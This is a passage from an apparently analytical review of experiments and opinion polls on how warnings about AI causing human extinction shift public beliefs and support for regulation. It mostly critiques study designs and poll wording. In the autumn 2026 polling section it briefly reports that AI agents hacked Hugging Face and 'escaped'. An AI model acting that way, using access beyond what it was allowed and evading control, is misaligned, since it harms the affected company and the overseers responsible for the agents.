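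None of this evidence can separate the effect of the extinction debate from that of ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022 and drew attention to nearly everything about AI. Work on bias could have received more money and publicity than before but still less than it would have received without the extinction debate. There is no sign, however, that legislators and funders abandoned present harms when extinction became a respectable topic.

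Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, once believed that warnings about extinction distract from immediate harms. He responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished distraction among individuals from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had not borne out either. He also thought that the two camps had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The blog post that quotes him claims that the politics of AI ethics has damaged the extinction cause, because officials in the American government came to dislike the word "safety". The post offers no systematic evidence for this claim, which is the distraction hypothesis in reverse and needs testing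 for the same reasons.

### From beliefs to support for regulation

Even if extinction news does little harm, campaigners still need to know whether it increases support for a law. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and in Study 2 they asked about policies for governing AI. These outcomes are the closest to what campaigners want, but the article's main text gives no results for them. Other academic experiments have measured support for regulation, mostly by comparing bad news about AI with good news or no news.

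An early experiment suggests that a single sentence has little effect on support for developing AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) told some Americans that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. They told others that it "will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither sentence. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Because the second sentence mixes extinction with ordinary disruption, the small drop can't be attributed to either one.

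Longer messages have had larger effects. In a 2025 experiment published in *Science Communication*, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described the benefits of AI for health, work, public safety and education, and the other described its dangers in the same areas, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The experiment largely tested near-term harms.

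On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 points but did not significantly reduce support for regulation. For campaigns facing a well-funded industry, this suggests that positive coverage of AI may make people more hopeful about the technology without turning them against regulating it.

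The comparison with the control group is flawed because the survey ended early for anyone in the two reading groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, while the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. The final groups were also very uneven, with 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the positive article and 877 who read the negative one, although the researchers may have planned this. Comparing the two articles with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the control group, because the same rule applied to both.

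Environmental messages produce a similar pattern. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, analysed the answers of 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would consume as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Half of each group saw the information attributed to a scientist and half to a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

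The researchers then asked whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 42, well on the side of regulation. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points and the positive one lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of both effects and used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in that direction. These gave p-values of 0.027 for the negative message and 0.069 for the positive one. A conventional two-sided test would double the p-value for the negative message to 0.054, so the evidence that bad news about energy increases support for regulation is suggestive at best.

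The same message made people 29 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on the environment and 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity. In both this experiment and the one in *Science Communication*, bad news changed beliefs roughly four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. One reason may be that people partly repeat what they have just read, as in the experiments with longtermist lectures. Another is that many people already favour regulation, which leaves fewer to persuade. Extinction headlines could also change beliefs more than support for policy, so a 0.25-point rise in how capable of catastrophe people think AI is might increase support for safety tests only very slightly.

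A more recent preprint, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks people on a seven-point scale whether AI requires regulation before they see any experimental material. Their answers can therefore show who already favours regulation, but not whether a message changed anyone's mind.

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of how soon a threat is expected. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Zhang told three groups of Americans, each given a different date, that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group received no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Menon and Zhang doubt that making a technological threat feel closer will win support for regulation or for help to people who lose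 their jobs.

Like Hoes and Gilardi's null results, the finding does not rule out small effects, and an experiment by Choi (2023) found that people saw more risk in AI when they read about effects in the near future. But if Menon and Zhang are right, the appeal of messages about jobs and children does not come from how soon the harm would occur. People may respond to them because they can picture the victim, or because they already believe that such things happen. In that case, showing people how extinction could happen would strengthen an extinction message more than telling them it could come within ten years.

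## Studies of extinction messages alone: fear, hope and before-and-after change

Several small studies compare different tones and arguments for warning about extinction, or measure what people think before and after they hear a warning. Most come from students or from people who want the public to worry more about AI, and only one study has an ordinary control group.

### Fear, hope and belief in a remedy

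Johanna Roniger ran the best-controlled study for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through malicious misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. "Hope" here meant confidence that the danger could be managed, not the hopeful vision of the future that the psychology professor recommended under Alexander's post.

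Participants rated existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, only a third as many people chose 1 as in the control group, and 9% chose 7, compared with 2% in the control group. A recruiter could be more interested in the increase at the top of the scale than in the change in the average.

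This fits poorly with the theory that people dismiss extinction because they avoid thinking about death, which Trippenbach and colleagues based on terror management research. If the theory were right, the fear article should have produced more answers of 1. Participants did find it less credible than the other articles, which weakened its effect on perceived risk, but the fear it aroused more than offset this.

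Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles significantly increased support compared with the control group. Average support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. With about 300 people in each group, the study would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, so tone may still have a small effect.

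People who read the hope article supported regulation as much as those who read the fear article, even though they thought the danger was smaller. Greater fear did go with greater support, but readers of the hope article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. Roniger concluded that belief in the effectiveness of regulation seems to matter even more than fear.

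Her experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the effect of the articles, because she randomised the articles but not the beliefs. People may have said an agency would work because they already wanted one. The question also reminded everyone, including the control group, of a regulator that many Americans know. A direct test would give everyone the fear article and give a random half an extra paragraph on how safety rules have worked in another industry.

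The fear article increased support for a drastic policy, a six-month pause in some AI development, more than the other articles did. People who felt more fear supported the pause more, and those who felt more hope supported it less. Describing a remedy that works may therefore help a campaign for safety tests but could weaken a campaign to halt development altogether.

The fear and hope articles both made people say they were more likely to look for information about AI risk and to start a conversation about it in the next six months, though these effects were fairly small. People who felt more fear or more hope also reported stronger intentions, but Roniger did not check whether anyone acted on them.

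In a reply to readers, Roniger noted that Republicans rated the risk higher but supported regulation less, so a more frightening message may not address what keeps them from supporting it. She also warned that this was her first study of its kind and that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of such dangers, pointed out that the study used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles could explain the differences.

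### News coverage before and after

The Observatory's own studies used real news items. In the first, in December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video, and everyone answered the same questions before and after. The items included a CNBC article mostly about the physicist Stephen Hawking and a CNN video built around an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat. The video did especially well. Otto posted the results, and a reader who replied doubted that Barrat's reputation was the reason, because the article about Hawking, who is far more famous, had unremarkable effects.

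Georgiadis used two measures. The first asked people twice to list, in order, the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. She counted a person's awareness as increased if AI appeared only on the second list or ranked higher there than on the first. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI but "technology" does not, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which reports a later survey with the same question. The second measure asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction within the century.

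On the first measure, awareness increased in 26% to 64% of people, depending on the item, averaging 40%. The Observatory's *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reported that the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The list is an easy test in that people who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity can guess what the survey is about. Even so, at most about half can have named AI straight after seeing the item, because more than 90% had not named it at the start. The test is also hard, because only three dangers fit on the list. Readers of the later survey objected that someone may know the arguments about AI and still think other dangers more likely. The Observatory agreed, but doubted that this made much difference.

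The second study, in April 2023, tested seven items on 50 Americans each and also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The table gives the results that the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports as numbers.

| Item | Named AI or ranked it higher | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
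| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | Not stated | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in each of the four outlets that did best on the first measure, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content, speaker and length. With 50 people per item, the 18-point gap between 48% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points. A commenter added that people on Prolific, the site that supplied the participants, are mostly liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Biden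 over Trump. Fox News might do better with its own viewers.

The study also asked about a six-month pause in training systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Before seeing the items, 24% of participants said that AI laboratories should pause and 22% said that the government should impose a pause if they didn't. Afterwards the figures were 39% and 35%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC interviews, in both of which a well-known professor argued for that pause. Viewers heard a warning and a proposal together from an expert, so the result can't be attributed to the warning alone.

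Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of each change the items caused. Answering a question once can change how people answer it the next time, and some people try to give the answers researchers seem to want. The Observatory also did not survey the participants again later. It suggested that about half of such effects last, a figure it had earlier quoted from research on newspaper opinion pieces.

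It has instead followed up by putting the extinction question to new samples. The share of Americans who named AI before seeing any material was 6.9% in the first study and 12.3% in the second, and has since reached 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The messages tested in 2022 and 2023 were new to many participants and might change fewer minds now.

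### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared an audience's answers to anonymous surveys before and after an hour-long live event, a much stronger intervention than a news item. At the event, held at Harvard University in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised common counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience.

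About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages.

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
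|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Most people did not change their answer, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but that 20-point step overstates the change.

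Newcomers probably moved most because the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts amounts to two people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI specialists who read various texts about AI safety, also found only a slight movement towards concern, too weak to show that the texts had any effect. The comparison by familiarity has a small flaw. The Harvard survey waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard before, and an hour with a specialist may have led some of them to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

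These results can't be generalized to the public, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book whose title is a warning that everyone will die, and more than half already put the risk at 40% or higher. The median answer was 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so there was little room for an increase, and the share rose to 96%. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and the least impressed may have been the most likely to skip the second.

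Social pressure is another problem, because people answered the speaker's questions just after hearing him make his case. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity can reduce this pressure but not eliminate it. They interpret the audience's greater confidence as a sign of clarity. But newcomers gained the most confidence, and an hour with a persuasive author could make them more confident whether or not the author was right.

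### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot with 100 Americans. Unlike the Observatory and the Harvard organisers, he did not record what people thought beforehand. He randomly assigned each person one of four texts: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which humans gradually lose control. People spent about three minutes on the material, then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation.

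Wilson found that after reading a warning, 79% of his 100 participants were more concerned and about 80% were more supportive of regulation. He concluded that people's perceptions are "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence. But 20 of the participants were friends and family, whom he thanked for listening to months of talk about AI risk. Everyone read a warning, so there was no comparison group.

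Wilson also cites an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate shift in concern. Cohen's f measures how far apart the averages for the four texts were. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same amount, even a large one. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant, so the gradual story may have ranked first by chance.

The larger problem is the question itself. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked whether some information made them more or less supportive of something often report what they think, not how their view has changed. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, but most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

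The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose 79 out of 100 people are already worried. All 100 read a text that changes nobody's level of concern, then answer a survey question about whether they are now more concerned, less concerned or unchanged. All 79 might choose "more concerned" because that option sounds closest to being worried. The survey would then show a large effect even though the text had none.

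To see how an experiment avoids this, suppose that people rate their worry from 0 to 10. Call a person's answer after reading the text *Y*(1), and the answer the same person would have given without it *Y*(0). The effect on that person is:

> *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

Nobody can observe a person's answers with and without the text at the same moment. A question about change therefore asks people to imagine how they would have answered without the text and report whether their actual answer is higher or lower. A randomised experiment doesn't rely on this imagined comparison, because it estimates the average *Y*(1) from the people who read the text and the average *Y*(0) from the control group. In the imaginary case, 79 in every 100 people would be worried in each group, so the difference would be about zero.

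Graham and Coppock checked self-reports against experiments of this kind. In one, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, the accusation had next to no effect on Democrats, who presumably would not have voted for him anyway, but lowered Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale. Across ten pieces of information, with the two parties counted separately, self-reported change was in the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons.

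When a control group is impossible, Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what they think now and, separately, what they would have thought without the information. This method got the direction of the effect wrong in only three of the 20 comparisons. The survey company SurveyMonkey tried both formats with a question about a new Covid-19 variant. Its *How to ask about attitude change* reports that 39% of people were "more concerned" under the direct question but only 17% under the two-part one. Wilson's 79% could be inflated in the same way, though we can't tell from his data by how much.

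### Which argument for extinction?

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested individual arguments in 2024. They asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, showed each person one of 11 arguments, and repeated the question. One of the 11 was a dummy that had the same introduction about a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

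In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If those percentages are exact, 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 15. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points, compared with 6.8 in the Observatory's first study. A short argument on a screen may be less persuasive than a news report with a recognisable speaker.

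The Observatory's percentage measure counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect, so it doesn't show how many people's estimates fell. By that rule, Grace and Young could have reported that the arguments worked on a fifth of their participants without mentioning the 15% whose estimates fell. Some of these changes are noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

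The result for the dummy argument, a warning about music, is more worrying. It was the third worst argument at raising estimates, as it should have been, but people rated it the third most compelling. A survey that measured only how compelling people found each argument would have made the dummy look like a good choice for campaigners.

In an early round, 21 people unexpectedly lowered their estimates, while seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Grace and Young think this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument, since estimates rose on average in later rounds without them. Campaigners usually face opposition, so this small result is worth testing properly. Estimates still rose when Soares faced counterarguments at Harvard, but he was there to answer them and his audience was more sympathetic.

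The argument from expert opinion performed worst, although campaigners use it constantly. The text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, whereas participants' own estimates averaged 24%. A commenter suggested that the experts' figure may have led some participants to lower their estimates. The argument might have done better without a figure.

The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control. One of them, set out in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that if AI gave people far more power, those who broadly agree today might choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent ranked lower. With only about 45 people per argument, the order could easily change in a larger study.

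### No rival message to beat

Warnings of extinction change people's answers. Roniger's study had a control group, so the change is hard to attribute to people being asked the same questions more than once. Hoes and Gilardi also found that extinction headlines had a modest effect compared with no headlines. Roniger provides controlled evidence that articles about catastrophic AI can increase support for regulation, which Hoes and Gilardi's main results do not.

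But Roniger's experiment can't show whether an article about extinction increases that support more than an article of the same length about chatbots harming children or about future generations, because no participants read either of those. Comparing her results with those of a separate experiment on near-term harms wouldn't settle the question, since the participants, dates, questions and control groups would differ as well as the message.

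The choice of outcome can also bias a comparison. Most of these studies asked how likely AI is to cause extinction, and a message about extinction has an obvious advantage on that question. A message about jobs could fail to change the answer and still persuade more people to support safety tests. Roniger's question about a federal agency would be a fairer test, because all the messages could be written to win support for it.

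## Opinion polls on AI and human extinction, 2023 to 2026

Experiments measure how far a message moves people, while opinion polls show where people stand before they hear one. Repeated poll questions can also show whether views are changing. If most voters already want AI companies to pass safety tests, a message arguing for tests has few people left to convince. A campaign might do better to make the issue matter more to people who already agree. Polls can't show which framing would achieve that, because they usually ask everyone the same questions without showing them a message first.

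### Broad support and little worry in 2023

In April 2023, weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21% did not. It also estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed one.

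About 72% of respondents said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Only 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Asked to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Forty-eight percent expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse.

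However, an estimated 67% of them thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Most of them doubted that extinction would follow, at least within 50 years. A short extinction message devoted to how intelligent AI will become is therefore an argument for something most readers already accept.

People who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to worry about it more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested this was because people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, but added that the question about harm may capture every kind of concern at once. People who thought extinction likely within 50 years were more inclined to support a pause, but the link with support for a federal agency was not robust. Similarly, Roniger's fear article had a clear advantage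 only on the pause.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample, 31% of whom disagreed, to explain their answers, and sorted the objections into themes. Each person could mention more than one theme.

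| Objection | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection is that other problems matter more, and the statement's wording made this objection likely by ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, and many brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Someone who rejects the comparison with nuclear war may still want a law on safety tests, so the 31% could overstate opposition to such a law. Among people who disagreed, younger ones were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), although the team found this while exploring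 the data and had not predicted it.

Many respondents who answered "not yet" seemed to think that nobody needs to act until AI can cause extinction. A campaigner could reply that safety rules take years to write, which is a different argument from insisting that the danger is enormous.

Rethink Priorities warned that the reasons people gave may be rationalisations. People who avoid thinking about death are unlikely to give that as a reason, so the answers can't rule out the theory that extinction messages fail because they make people feel threatened. The answers do show that disbelief is common among those who reject the statement.

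### Extinction among 18 dangers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered American voters and 118 AI researchers about 18 dangers from advanced AI. These included job losses, discrimination, lost privacy, terrorist weapons, war between the United States and China, and human extinction. Participants estimated the chance that each danger would happen "in the next decade or two" and rated its impact on a scale from negligible to catastrophic.

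Both groups thought existential dangers much less likely than economic and ethical ones, but more damaging. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought extinction less likely than immediate harms, but rated the two about equal in impact. The difference may come from the scales, because people who rate 18 dangers on a scale with "catastrophic" at the top have more reason to reserve the top for the worst.

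Voters rated the dangers as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Neither sample is strong, because the team emailed 8,000 researchers to recruit 120, and the voter sample, once weighted to be representative, was about as informative as 140 people chosen at random.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues claim that their findings effectively nullify the debate over near-term and long-term risks, because people take all kinds of risk seriously. But that debate is largely about how to divide money and legislators' time, and survey respondents did not have to divide any resources between the risks.

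### The position in autumn 2026

Americans polled in September 2026 had heard far more about AI going wrong than those polled earlier. News broke over the summer that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. In September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that above 10% within a decade, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

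Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, which the research firm Public First ran from 13 to 15 September, asked about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the full range of answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very small risk | 15% |
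| No risk | 7% |
| Don't know | 15% |

The top three answers add up to 63%. Politico summarised this as 63% saying AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Taken literally, that wording covers 78%, because people who see a very small risk also think it could happen. Counting only those who saw more than a moderate risk would give 37%. Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and across the six countries between 55% and 65% chose one of the top three answers, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

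Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger majority worried about people using it to do harm. An extinction message can be about either danger. Campaigners usually stress loss of control, but a message about someone using AI to make a weapon may meet less resistance. That would fit the forced-choice test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which weapons did fairly well.

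Americans rate loss of control over AI and the threat to jobs as about equally important for the government to address. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

Support for safety rules is higher still. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of the sample must support the standards without that concern. A campaign for such standards has little room to raise support, whichever harm it emphasises.

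### Why the percentages do not make a trend

The difference between these figures and those from 2023 may not mean that fear of extinction has risen sharply. One of the 2023 figures comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a question that 20,810 American adults answered on 3 April. The table lists it with the others.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers counted | Share |
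|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Likelihood that AI will cause extinction, with no time limit | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
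| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Single most likely cause of extinction | AI | 4% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Moderate risk or higher | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The 22% and the 63% come from differently worded questions, so they don't show that belief in extinction nearly tripled. In the spring of 2023, answers already ranged from 4% to 46% depending on the question. Removing the time limit raises the percentage by including people who expect a disaster in 200 years. "Moderate risk" also differs from "moderately likely", which is about probability alone. Someone may call a 2% chance of human extinction a moderate risk because so much is at stake.

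Questions about concern are vaguer. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might answer YouGov's question based on how likely they think the end of humanity is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who thinks this very unlikely can still honestly say they are somewhat concerned.

The answer options also affect results. Rethink Priorities let people pick one cause of extinction, and 8% picked a pandemic. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people could pick up to three, and 26% included a pandemic. Two polls from early 2023 differed even more on whether AI will do more good than harm. Monmouth University found that 9% expected more good, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile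 machines, and Rethink Priorities offered more intermediate answers between good and harm.

Comparing results from different pollsters is misleading even when their questions are nearly identical. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll of January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64% in the October poll in the Los Angeles Times. Read as a trend, these figures would mean that concern about the pace of AI fell between May and October, even though AI agents hacked a company that summer.

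Wording does not always change the result. In 2023, YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month AI pause, including one with an opposing view, and support stayed between 58% and 61%.

### Belief, worry and salience

Unusually, Rethink Priorities asked about belief and everyday worry separately in its 2023 poll. Most of the 2026 polls ask about belief or concern and raise the subject themselves, so they don't show how often people think about AI unprompted.

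Pollsters have to compare AI with other issues to measure its salience. The Seismic Foundation did this in 2025 and found that AI ranked low among public problems. However, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI ranked high in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Fear of AI harming the political process came third and fear of it hurting the economy seventh, both above climate change. The university collected the answers in the spring, before the summer's incidents.

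The two results need not conflict, because people can fear something without making it a political priority. Fear of another world war came second in Chapman's ranking, yet few people choose a candidate on that basis. The ranking is also awkward for campaigners who plan to talk about jobs, because fear of AI replacing people at work only just made the top 25, well below fear of what AI could do to elections and the economy. In another poll that RealClearPolling covered, people who had to name their biggest concern chose higher electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%) more often than job losses (21%).

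In a discussion at The Argument, an American political magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the public treat AI as an important issue. The hacking incident was arguably a small crisis, so polls from before and after it are somewhat relevant to this concern.

### Did the warnings and incidents change opinion?

Measuring changes in opinion requires a question that the same pollster has asked more than once in the same words. Few such questions exist, and Our World in Data, which tracks American attitudes to AI, notes that most surveys cover only one point in time. The table lists the most relevant repeated questions.

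| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good in daily life | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

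YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the largest change, but it took place over three years, so the events of one summer may account for little of it. Concern may also have dipped in between. YouGov found that 46% of all adults were concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey with the same wording in late 2024. If the 2024 figure is comparable, the recent rise is steeper than a comparison with 2023 implies.

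Warnings that everybody could hear don't easily explain why only liberals' views shifted. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and conservatives may be following his lead, while liberals may distrust a technology whose fast development he supports. If so, AI is becoming a partisan issue, and liberals and conservatives could soon react very differently to the same extinction message. The parties are still not far apart on whether AI threatens humanity. Politico found that 61% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats saw at least a moderate risk.

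The polls closest to the events show less change. Quinnipiac polled in March and September, before and after both the hacking and the resignation, and views on whether AI does more harm than good hardly changed. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the rise from 36% to 39% reached the highest level since the news agency Reuters and the pollster Ipsos began asking in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, the margin of error on this three-point change is nearly four points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is more definite that concern was rising in late September.

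Part of the decline in opinion of AI came before the September warnings. Gallup (2026), published in July, found that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about where it had been in 2023 (40%). Attributing the whole change between 2025 and autumn 2026 to the warnings would therefore overstate their effect.

Even a clear jump in September would not show what caused it. The resignation, the executives' appeals and the news about escaped agents reached the public within weeks of one another, and people who gave warnings could cite the incidents as proof. An election campaign and disputes over data centres were also under way. A poll has no control group that heard about the hacking but not the warnings. The same problem arose in Britain, where YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) recorded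 a sudden rise in the share of people naming AI among the most likely causes of extinction, just after ChatGPT had become famous and experts had signed the extinction statement.

In a September poll by the firm Opinium, almost one in four British adults said that warnings about the threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or give it up, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Graham and Coppock's findings are a reason to distrust people's accounts of what influenced them. Records of the same people's AI use in August and October would be better evidence that their behaviour had changed, but not of why it changed.

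## From survey answers to lasting persuasion and recruitment

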